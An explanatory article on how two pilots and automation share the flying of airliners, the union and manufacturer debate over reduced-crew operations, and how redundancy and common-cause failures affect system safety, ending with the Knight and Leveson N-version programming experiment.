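# Pilots, automation and redundancy in aviation and transport safety

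## How an airliner is flown by two pilots and its automation

Two pilots fly a modern airliner, and automated systems do most of the steering between take-off and landing. The pilots decide where the aircraft should go and how fast, enter those decisions into the automation, and check that the aircraft follows them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, defines automation in the *Automation* chapter (2003) of its design standard as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do.

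Much of the cockpit fits that definition. Around 1950 a long-range airliner had five people on the flight deck, and equipment has since taken over much of the work of three of them. Some manufacturers now want parts of long flights to be flown with one pilot at the controls, which pilot unions oppose. Whether that would be safe depends on what the two pilots and the machines each do now, and on how far they make up for each other's errors.

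### Two roles and three systems

At any moment one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. According to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations from the intended path, and intervenes if necessary. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, but under the US Code of Federal Regulations the pilot in command, normally the captain, is responsible in either role for the safety of everyone aboard.

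The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, states that the pilot flying keeps that role when the autopilot is on and that both pilots should be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time. When the pilot flying has to attend to something else, that pilot hands over control aloud, the other accepts aloud, and they add a short briefing on the state of the aircraft.

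Three systems do most of the automatic flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, an altitude or a path. The autothrottle (Airbus calls its version autothrust) sets engine power. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route, calculates a path and target speeds from the aircraft's weight and the winds, and sends them to the other two. The flight director shows the pitch and bank needed to follow the path on the pilot's display, so that a pilot can follow the same guidance by hand.

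### One flight

Details differ between aircraft types and airlines, but before an ordinary flight the crew load the route, weights and forecast winds into the flight management system. A mistyped weight can give a wrong take-off speed, so the pilots check each other's entries and compare the results with rough figures they know from memory. The FAA recommends such checks because these systems are "correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong".

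On the runway the autopilot is off. The pilot flying steers, and on most types the autothrottle sets and holds take-off thrust. The pilot monitoring watches the engine instruments and the airspeed, and calls out the speed after which the crew will no longer try to stop and the speed at which the pilot flying should raise the nose. Once the aircraft is climbing, the pilot flying asks for the landing gear to come up, and the pilot monitoring moves the lever. The flight management system already holds the first turn and the climb speeds, and the flight director shows how to follow them.

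Between a few hundred and a few thousand feet, the pilot flying engages the autopilot, which then follows the stored route while the autothrottle holds climb thrust. The pilot monitoring retracts the flaps on request, reads the checklist and talks to air traffic control. When a controller clears the flight to a new altitude, the pilot monitoring reads the clearance back, the pilot flying sets the altitude on the autopilot's control panel, and both check it. Small distractions matter here. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers at 10,000 feet during both climb and descent. It distracted one pilot just when new frequencies and altitudes were likely, and the airline dropped it.

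During cruise, the autopilot holds altitude and track, the autothrottle holds speed, and the flight management system continually updates its estimates of arrival time and the fuel that will be left. The pilot flying watches the flight path. The pilot monitoring compares the fuel with the plan, collects weather reports and changes radio frequencies. Little else may happen for hours. Very long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting while two remain at the controls.

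The flight management system also calculates where the descent should begin. At that point the autothrottle reduces thrust towards idle and the autopilot lowers the nose to follow the calculated path. If a tailwind increases the speed, the pilot flying extends the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag. The pilot monitoring handles the controllers' instructions and checks each altitude as the aircraft reaches it.

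Many runways have an instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams that mark the runway's centreline and the correct slope down to it over the last few miles. The autopilot can follow both beams while the autothrottle holds the approach speed. The flight management system still holds the route to fly if the crew abandon the landing. The pilot monitoring lowers the flaps and gear on request and calls out deviations. If the aircraft is slightly above the slope, the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", referring to the marks on the display, and the pilot flying answers and corrects. If two such calls get no response, the pilot monitoring announces that he or she has control and climbs away for another attempt. Otherwise the pilot flying usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. In fog, the autopilot can make the landing while both pilots supervise, if the aircraft and runway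 have suitable equipment.

On average, pilots fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually at the beginning and end, according to operational data cited by the FAA.

### Modes and limits

An airliner's automation has many modes, so knowing only that the autopilot is on is not enough to predict what it will do. The mode determines what the automation controls and how it responds to a given input. For example, in a climb the engines are already at climb thrust, so the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. In level cruise the autopilot uses the nose to hold altitude, so the autothrottle controls speed with thrust. If the pilot flying increases the selected speed by 20 knots during the climb, the nose drops and the climb gets shallower. The same change in cruise increases thrust, and the aircraft stays at its altitude.

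Some modes also change without pilot action, for instance when a climbing aircraft nears the selected altitude and the autopilot starts to level off. The flight mode annunciator, usually a strip of short labels at the top of each pilot's main display, shows which modes are active. Because a selector shows only what the pilot asked for, the FAA advises pilots to check the annunciator after every change and after any distraction. Pilots sometimes lose track of which modes are active, and the results have sometimes been fatal.

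Another kind of automation, flight envelope protection, limits or resists commands that would take the aircraft outside the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. An example is a pull on the controls hard enough to stall the wing. Manufacturers differ on how firm to make the limit.

When the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, pilots need to know what the automation is doing before they can choose whether to disconnect it, switch to a simpler mode or leave it alone. The FAA gives an example of each. In the first, a pilot has changed the route in the flight management system and expects a level right turn at constant speed, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up, so the pilot immediately disconnects both the autopilot and the autothrottle. In the second, the computed descent path is not working as expected, so the pilot selects a simpler mode that holds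 a chosen rate of descent. In the third, the aircraft sinks below the slope and loses speed, but the pilot leaves the automation alone because it has detected wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and has already switched to its escape guidance.

### Four functions to automate

A cockpit can be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. Earlier work by Sheridan and Verplank had ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) introduced what is now the standard description, which separates four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

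Collision avoidance on an airliner involves all four functions. The system acquires information by interrogating the transponders of nearby aircraft, and analyses it by calculating whether any of them is on a converging path. If one is, the system decides on a climb or a descent and announces it. On most airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, so the fourth function stays manual, although some newer Airbus types can fly it through the autopilot. In cruise navigation, by contrast, the pilots and the controller agree on a change of route and the autopilot carries it out.

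The scheme is useful for arguments about crew size, since "more automation" can mean a better warning, a machine that chooses an action for the pilot, or a machine that carries one out. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They proposed judging a design first by its effects on the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), complacency and skill, and then by the equipment's reliability.

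### From five to two

Airliner crews shrank as equipment replaced crew members, though other factors also played a part. *Going Solo* (Barnhart, 2009), an opinion piece by a pilot and head of a university aviation department, lists the crew of a Boeing Stratocruiser as a captain, first officer, flight engineer, navigator and radio operator. Smaller and more reliable electronics made the radio operator unnecessary. Radio beacons replaced the navigator over land, and inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own accelerations, did so over oceans. The flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems on a wall of gauges, remained until microprocessors arrived in the late 1970s.

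Frow, in *Flight deck changes over 50 years*, recalls the same period as a pilot who joined the British airline BOAC in 1958, and warns that these are only memories. To fix a position by three stars, a navigator needed more than ten minutes of calculation and then three timed sights with a sextant, and the position was a quarter of an hour old by the time it was on the chart. The Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970 with inertial navigation, gave crews their position instantly. But Frow remembers that pilots took over the radio and, for a time, the navigator's work before machines did. He also remembers flight engineers as effective monitors, because they sat further back and could see what both pilots were doing, and he says an engineer's intervention prevented a bad outcome several times. Checking the pilots was never the formal reason for the post, so a list of the engineer's gauges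 would not have shown that engineers did it.

Law and labour disputes also shaped crew size. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) gives a chronology that begins in 1931, when most American airliners still had one pilot. A 1948 rule required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced that weight limit with an assessment of workload and approved the twin-engine DC-9 for two pilots. It approved the Boeing 737 for two in 1967. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union in the United States and Canada, wanted a third crew member, and United Airlines flew the 737 with three until 1981, as Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* recounts. ALPA now writes that Boeing required three at first, partly because of union policy, but according to the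 task force's chronology, the aircraft was certified for two from the start, and arbitrators and union contracts added the third crew member.

The dispute reached a crisis after the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that an agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981. Three days later, President Reagan appointed McLucas, a former head of the FAA, with a NASA pilot and an Air Force general, to settle the question. Supporters of a third crew member argued that two people could be overloaded in common situations, that automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed, that crowded airspace made a third pair of eyes necessary, and that a pilot might become incapacitated. Opponents replied that a third person with little to do would grow bored and distract the other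 two.

Boeing analyzed accident statistics and found a better record for two-person crews, but Hinz, of Western Airlines, found a better record for three-person crews using the causes determined by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates American transport accidents. McLucas and colleagues compiled their own data, complained about its quality, and judged the two-person record at least as good as the three-person record. They also noted that there were no fatal accidents in more than four million scheduled passenger flights in 1980, but that total includes flights with three-person crews, so it can't be used to compare the two crew sizes.

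The task force unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. It found that two could "potentially" also safely fly the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, all still in development, and that size alone was no reason for a larger crew. For long-range aircraft, its condition was that particularly long flights, for example those over eight hours, have relief crews. It also wanted better measurement of workload in certification, and training for pilots to recognise subtle incapacitation in a colleague.

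The decline in airliner crews from five people to two is a weaker reason to expect single-pilot crews than Barnhart suggests. The radio operator, the navigator and the engineer each had a specialist task that could move to equipment or to the pilots, and the two remaining pilots still checked each other. Removing the pilot monitoring would remove the person who checks the pilot flying.

### The rules today

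A U.S. airline must carry at least the crew for which the FAA certified the aircraft, and the Code of Federal Regulations also requires at least two pilots, one in command and the other second in command. Even if the FAA certified an airliner for one pilot, the two-pilot rule would have to change before an airline could fly it with one. For smaller commercial operators, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Composition of flight crew* requires a second pilot on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats.

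In Europe, Regulation (EU) No 965/2012 requires at least two pilots on large aeroplanes in commercial air transport. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation rules, has studied leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise. It concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets international standards, which its member states put into national law. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots' unions before the EU institutions, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) brings together national pilots' associations from around the world.

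## What pilot unions argue and what manufacturers reply

Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, propose extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one of the two pilots on board rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly from take-off to landing. ALPA, the ECA and IFALPA oppose both forms of "reduced-crew operations".

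ALPA published its first white paper on the subject, *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*, in 2019. The union concluded that the safety risks far outweighed any benefit, citing simulator trials in which pairs of pilots flew more accurately than pilots alone. On 27 March 2023, ALPA, the ECA, IFALPA and the pilot coalitions of the Star Alliance, Oneworld and SkyTeam airlines launched a campaign called "Safety Starts with 2". ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) describes the campaign's advertising, press conferences and lobbying. In June 2024, the union made its case more fully in *A Gamble with Safety*.

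The unions have also taken their case to the ICAO Assembly, the meeting of all ICAO's member states. In 2022 IFALPA and Costa Rica argued there against eMCO. The Assembly declined to start work on the subject but did not rule it out. For the 2025 Assembly, IFALPA submitted *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (A42-WP/521, dated 29 August) with the ITF, an international federation of transport workers' unions, and IFATCA, which represents air traffic controllers' associations. It was an information paper, which puts a view on record but requires no decision from the Assembly.

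### Four claims

These documents mix several arguments. It helps to separate them because each depends on different facts, and some are more about automation in general than about the number of pilots.

Pilot unions argue that pilots deal with failures no designer foresaw. One of ALPA's examples is United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. The DC-10's tail engine broke up in cruise, and debris cut the hydraulic lines that moved the control surfaces. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and reached Sioux City, where 184 people survived the crash landing and 112 died.

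This justifies a two-pilot rule only if such failures happen often enough to matter, pilots solve them more often than the automation that would replace them, and two pilots solve them more often than one. Flight 232 is weak evidence on the last point, because four people worked on the problem: two pilots, a flight engineer and a training pilot who happened to be on board. ALPA thinks a single pilot would probably have failed, which is plausible, but two might have failed as well. The union also cites observations of normal flights, which found that crews managed a malfunction on 20 percent of them. That figure covers malfunctions in general, so it does not show how often a crew had to improvise.

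ALPA quotes William Kaliardos of the FAA at length. He calls unforeseen events "unknown unknowns" and argues that replacing people with automation moves errors elsewhere, often to places where they do more harm. But he is more cautious than the union. He describes the idea that people adapt better to surprises as a belief, and he allows that machine learning may be changing it. ALPA wrote in 2024 that fully replicating a pilot's adaptability would take artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level reasoning, and that experts thought this was several decades away. It took that estimate from a 2022 book chapter, which is old for this field.

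A second pilot is also a backup if the first collapses, and a check on the first one's mistakes. The evidence for the backup role is more direct. In 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet, leaving the captain hanging partly outside, and the first officer landed the aircraft about 22 minutes later. ALPA also cites an FAA circular that counted 32 cases of incapacitation among small charter operators, with 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. Over the same period the FAA counted 51 airline cases in which the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. These are counts, not rates, but they are a serious problem for SiPO. They bear less directly on eMCO, which keeps another pilot on board. Safety in eMCO depends on how soon the automation detects the problem and wakes that pilot, and how soon the pilot can then fly safely.

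The value of the check depends on the second pilot watching closely, speaking up, and not making the same mistake as the first. ALPA supports this part of its case mostly with textbooks on human error and crew coordination. However, EASA's researchers found no technical substitute for the check.

The case for a second pilot also depends on that pilot not bringing a comparable danger into the cockpit. *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai Boeing 737 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with an axe in an alleged attempt to crash the aircraft. The jet fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. Two pilots who had been sitting in the cabin took over and landed in Saudi Arabia, according to Adam's *Why were 4 pilots aboard flydubai flight 1073?* In IANS's *Flydubai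 aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot* (2026), the president of the Federation of Indian Pilots makes the claim in the title but warns that it is too early to judge the motive.

The case complicates both sides' arguments. The second pilot was apparently the threat, and airline executives conceded that such a person is hard to guard against. But a lone pilot who wanted to crash would have no one else in the cockpit to stop them, and under eMCO the only other pilot might be asleep.

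The unions also argue that pilots must be able to understand the automation and override it. ALPA points to the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and two crashes in which it activated wrongly killed 346 people. Both aircraft had two pilots, so the crashes are better evidence for disclosure and training than for any particular crew size.

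A power to override makes flying safer only if pilots are usually right when they disagree with the machine, and have the time and information to know it. Sometimes they would be wrong to intervene, as in the FAA's wind-shear example, where the best thing a pilot could do was leave the automation alone. Pilots may also reject good advice that they don't understand. Sadler and colleagues, whose 2016 study ALPA cites, found that when the risk was high, pilots were less likely to trust an automated flight planner if they could see little of how it worked.

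Overriding becomes harder to arrange when there is only one pilot. Some schemes would let a pilot on the ground use a data link to help the pilot on board, or to take over if that pilot passed out. ALPA warns that an attacker might get into the link. A cockpit switch could cut the link off, but then the ground pilot could no longer help or take over. This is one of ALPA's better technical arguments, because even with more capable automation, either the cockpit or the ground must have final control, and each choice leaves a risk.

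The last claim is that pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose the skill they need when the automation fails, and ALPA wants them to get more practice. The claim applies to any automated cockpit, whatever the number of pilots. It matters for crew size because a lone pilot would have to fly by hand while doing every other task, which ALPA says is impossible to do reliably in today's airliners. eMCO itself would remove very little hand-flying, since the autopilot already flies the cruise.

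IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA raise a different concern about skill that does apply to eMCO. They argue that junior pilots learn by working beside senior ones throughout the flight, and that time alone in the cockpit would reduce this learning just as thousands of experienced pilots are about to retire. The argument depends on much of this learning happening during the cruise, but the three federations give no evidence that it does.

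The unions' claims are in some tension, because the more skill pilots have lost, the less anyone can count on them to rescue an aircraft from an unforeseen failure. The unions propose more training to address this.

### The technology the unions want

The unions do not oppose new cockpit technology in principle. In June 2026 ALPA's president asked Congress to make airlines install more of it (Ambrosi, 2026, *Written Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*). His main example was the collision between a PSA Airlines jet and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The jet's collision-avoidance system gave its first warning about 19 seconds before impact, and such systems suppress some functions near airports.

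Ambrosi wants a system called ADS-B In, a cockpit receiver that picks up the position broadcasts most aircraft already send (ADS-B Out). It can show the surrounding traffic on a display and give spoken alerts with the direction, distance and relative height of an aircraft that comes too close. He cited simulations in which accident investigators found that the crew would have had considerably earlier warning. The same equipment can warn pilots about traffic on a runway.

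He also objected to the cheaper option of showing the traffic on a tablet. A pilot would have to look down to see it, might be using the tablet for something else, and might not hear its alerts. Army helicopter pilots told investigators that they did not monitor their tablets on the low-level routes around Washington, because flying took too much of their attention.

In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, ADS-B In automates gathering and analysing information, while the crew still decides what to do and carries out the manoeuvre. It also doesn't replace either pilot. The testimony therefore shows that the union welcomes some automation, but it doesn't show how the union would respond to a machine that did the second pilot's work well.

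In a position paper that ALPA quotes, the ECA asks manufacturers why, if the new systems are so good, they don't install them in cockpits with two pilots. The question exposes a weakness in EASA's standard of an equivalent level of safety, which compares one pilot and new equipment with today's two-pilot operation. A one-pilot arrangement could meet that standard and still be less safe than two pilots with the same new equipment. Whether that matters depends partly on how much safety the second pilot would still add, and at what cost.

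### The manufacturers' case

Aircraft manufacturers argue that with existing automation, one pilot can fly long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps, and that new systems, procedures and training would make up for the missing colleague. This summary comes from Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), a study for EASA by Dutch and German aerospace researchers. Forbes' Bosnian-language article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* lists further arguments from supporters: little happens in cruise, airlines are short of pilots and would save on pay and training, and cockpit crews have been shrinking for decades.

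According to Forbes, Airbus and Dassault approached EASA in 2017, and Airbus said that year that the technology would be ready on some of its aircraft by 2025. Forbes also cites a Reuters report that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on long flights with one pilot in the cockpit most of the time, and that Lufthansa had run trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

Airbus has also considered single-pilot flying beyond the cruise. According to ALPA's summary of a 2023 article in *Aviation Week*, Airbus showed the cargo airline FedEx plans for two freighters in early 2022. The larger, an A350, would use eMCO. The smaller, an A321, would start with two pilots and later be approved to fly with one, from take-off to landing, by 2030. Airbus and EASA have since backed away from the early dates. Still, the plans give the unions a concrete reason to fear that eMCO would lead to SiPO, and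 Rutten and colleagues report that manufacturers see SiPO as a possible next step.

Outsiders find it hard to judge how mature the automation is. Rutten and colleagues say manufacturers gave them no details of the systems meant to help two pilots brief each other at handovers, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. EASA's verdict that nobody can yet demonstrate equivalent safety partly reflects such gaps, and it leaves open whether eMCO could eventually be safe.

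Small jets offer a little indirect evidence. *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that in September 2026 the FAA stopped granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certified for two. With one pilot, those aircraft had accidents at about twice the rate of single-pilot Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison cannot measure what a second pilot adds. It fits the idea that an aircraft designed for two pilots is harder to fly safely alone, which would support both the manufacturers' argument for new cockpits and the unions' argument against flying present ones with one pilot. But the FAA also found improper training and falsified records under the exemptions, which may account for some of the difference.

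The manufacturers' side also promises better rest, though the gain depends on whether eMCO is compared with a three-pilot or a two-pilot crew. On a nine-hour cruise, three pilots can each rest for three hours if two are always at the controls. Two pilots under eMCO could each rest for up to four and a half hours, minus the time for waking up and handing over, but each would spend the other half of the cruise alone at the controls. Two-pilot crews today get much less rest, as EASA's guidance allows a cockpit nap of up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

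Rutten and colleagues agree that eMCO would give pilots more opportunities to rest, but could not say whether pilots would be less tired. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA reply that sleep on board is often poor and that early results from the same EASA programme showed more fatigue in the pilot left alone.

Fatigue is a problem with today's crews. In October 2026 the ECA published a survey of 7,200 European pilots, reported in AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). Of those who answered, 76.8 percent had had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Either side can use the result, because pilots plainly need more rest, but a pilot who falls asleep alone has no colleague to notice.

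### Whether it would save money

Limits on working hours largely determine how many pilots a long flight carries. Saj Ahmad, an aviation analyst, explains the calculation in Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026). An airline adds up the duty period, including preparation, the flight, likely delays and time-zone changes. If the total exceeds the limit for two pilots, the airline must add a third, and if it exceeds the limit for three, a fourth. An airline could therefore drop a relief pilot under eMCO only if regulators let two pilots work a longer duty period because they can sleep during it.

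In chapter 3.1 of their report, Rutten and colleagues went through an airline's costs, including fuel, crew, maintenance and airport charges, and found that eMCO would leave most of them unchanged. Assuming that the EU keeps its present limits on flight time, they wrote that economic benefits are "currently not expected". There would certainly be new costs, because the industry would have to develop systems to detect an incapacitated pilot, keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot arrives, hold down the workload of a pilot flying alone, and help a returning pilot catch up. Airlines would also need new procedures and some extra training, which the researchers expect to cost little compared with what airlines already spend on training. The chapter gives no monetary estimates.

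The finding is narrower than it sounds, because the assumption about flight-time limits removes the main source of savings. According to the same report, eMCO is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights. The report accepts that longer duty periods might bring economic benefits, but it found no sign that regulators plan to allow them.

ALPA calls a single-pilot crew an "extremely lucrative" prospect for airlines, while IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA predict that eMCO would raise airlines' costs. Both could be right, because SiPO would save a pilot's pay on every flight, whereas eMCO could save only relief pilots' pay, and only if the limits changed.

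Airlines have been less vocal than manufacturers. ALPA's president said in 2023 that North American passenger airlines and the long-established European ones were not interested, but would come under pressure if competitors went ahead. This is a union leader's account of employers' views, so it deserves some caution.

### What each side stands to gain

The unions also object to the manufacturers' commercial motive. "No business case justifies reducing the crew on the flight deck," Ambrosi told IFALPA's conference in April 2026, according to ALPA.

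Pilots also have an economic interest. ALPA represents nearly 80,000 of them, and fewer pilots per aircraft would mean fewer jobs and less bargaining power. Unions often raise safety and pay in the same demand. In The Tribune's *Pilots flag Air India exodus*, a separate union, the Airline Pilots' Association of India, warns that losing experienced pilots could make flying less safe and asks for competitive pay and better retirement benefits to keep them. The union mentions three incidents in 2026 but says it does not attribute them to inexperience. The risk may be real, and the union's members would also benefit from the pay and retirement benefits it requests.

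Union opposition to eMCO is weak evidence that it is dangerous, because a union would oppose it whether it cared only about jobs or cared only about safety and believed eMCO dangerous. A manufacturer's enthusiasm is likewise weak evidence that its product works. ALPA's history is another reason for caution, since the 1981 task force rejected its similar case for a third crew member. But that decision still left two pilots in the cockpit, and the accident records and simulator results are the same whatever the motives of the people who cite them.

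Both sides have an interest in the outcome, which is a good reason to look for what each has left out. ALPA's list of emergencies contains only cases in which it credits two or more pilots with averting a worse outcome, and none in which the second pilot missed the error. ALPA also notes that nobody collects statistics on the accidents that pilots avert. The manufacturers leave out the details of the systems on which their argument depends.

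ALPA's suspicion of EASA now looks less justified. In 2024 the union wrote that EASA had put economics before safety and had decided to support the manufacturers before studying the risks. A year later, EASA's own contractors reported that equivalent safety could not be demonstrated and that they expected no savings under current rules. ALPA credits pressure from pilots for EASA's change of course. Pilots did have a way to apply that pressure, since *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists IFALPA and the ECA in the project's consultation group, along with Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the airlines' association IATA. The subject was so sensitive that EASA asked the project team to stop updating its website and kept the project out of public conferences.

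Public disagreement about reduced crews is hard to find among pilots' organisations, though individual pilots do dissent. Barnhart's 2009 essay, for example, treated a single pilot as the next step. *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026), a global study supported by IFALPA, describes pilots as facing an "existential threat" from artificial intelligence. People in that position have little reason to argue publicly for smaller crews. The unions' agreement also counts for less than their number suggests. ALPA is IFALPA's largest member, and both run the same campaign with the ECA, so their views are closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

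## How redundancy works in aircraft systems and how it fails

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that a single failure does not disable it. For this reason an airliner has more than one engine, hydraulic system, generator and flight computer, and the second pilot is partly a backup as well. Spare equipment protects a flight only if its parts would fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent backups together, as when ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

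### How rare a failure must be

Regulators allow a failure to happen more often if it would do less harm. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the US rule for airliner systems, defines the more serious classes of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a rough limit on how often failures in each class may happen. The European rules are nearly the same.

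| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted frequency, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

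The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to do better, so they required all catastrophic system failures together to be rarer than one in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion hours.

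The figure of one hundred was assumed for convenience rather than counted. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion limit because aircraft designed to it have had an acceptable service record. It also warns that the limit is not a target for accident rates, and that a calculated probability below it proves little if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Aircraft systems must also be designed so that no single failure can be catastrophic, regardless of its probability. Designers have to assume that any one component will fail on any flight. The FAA defines a single failure as any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. Bombardier, a Canadian manufacturer, asked the FAA to limit the definition to one occurrence affecting one component. The FAA refused because it wants manufacturers to treat a shared failure of several components as one failure. Under this rule,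 two computers with the same programming error therefore offer no protection against that error.

No manufacturer can confirm by testing that a system fails only once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure or estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often the failures would coincide. The result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently.

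### Comparing, voting and different designs

A channel is a complete set of equipment that can perform a function. Comparing the outputs of two channels can show that one is wrong, but usually not which one. This is enough if the aircraft can manage without the function. On the Airbus A310, two different programs running on two different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wing for take-off and landing. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the system disconnects, and the crew can land without it. Swedish railways used the same idea around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

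A train can stop at a red signal, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a function that it needs continuously must keep working when its redundant channels disagree. With three channels, a voter can compare the outputs and use the one that at least two agree on, which keeps the function running if one channel is faulty.

A system with three voting channels can still fail if the voter fails, or if a fire, a power failure or a leaking pipe disables all three channels together. Designers therefore separate the channels physically and give them different power supplies. But separation cannot protect three identical computers from an error in their shared program. Dissimilar channels, built by different teams with different processors or programs, are meant to prevent a single error from disabling every channel.

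### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each of two channels fails once in 10,000 hours, and that either can do the whole job. These figures are illustrative and describe no real aircraft. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of failures have a cause that disables both channels. The chance of that happening in a given hour is

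0.05 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million,

or once in 200,000 hours. The remaining, independent failures coincide only about nine times in a billion hours, so the shared cause accounts for more than 99 percent of the total. The pair fails about 500 times as often as the first calculation predicted.

Adding a third channel barely helps if the shared cause disables that one too. Three independent channels would all fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours, but the shared cause still disables all three five times in a million hours. To reduce that rate to once in a billion hours, no more than one failure in 100,000 could be a shared one. Engineers would need about a billion hours of operation to observe 100,000 failures, so they cannot measure this fraction directly either.

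The FAA would reject this design if its failure would be catastrophic, no matter how low the calculated probability of failure, because a shared cause counts as a single failure. Manufacturers therefore have to look for shared causes. The FAA's examples include burst pressure vessels, overheating, fluid leaks, loss of power, mistakes in maintenance or design, and a sensor that supplies several systems.

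Hidden failures can make the calculation similarly inaccurate. If nobody checks the backup channel for 1,000 hours at a time, there is on average about a 5 percent chance that it has already failed when the main channel does. The aircraft would then lose both channels about five times in a million hours, even if the failures have no shared cause. The FAA's guidance suggests limiting the time a dangerous failure can stay hidden so that the failure rate multiplied by that time is no more than 1 in 1,000. For this channel, the limit would be ten hours.

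The figures also change when the danger includes wrong outputs as well as missing ones. With the same failure rate and independent channels, two of three voting channels would be wrong in about three of every 100 million hours. A compared pair would shut itself down about once in 5,000 hours, since a fault in either channel is enough. Voting keeps the function going through most of those faults, but it fails if two channels make the same mistake.

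### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Hardware that wears out can plausibly be assumed to fail independently, since two pumps seldom wear out in the same hour. Programs do not wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. The success of redundant hardware therefore does not automatically carry over to software, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out.

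N-version programming is an attempt to make software more reliable through redundancy. Several teams separately write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter selects the majority answer. This could greatly improve reliability if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first large experiment designed to test that assumption.

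Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

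Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99 percent of cases. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

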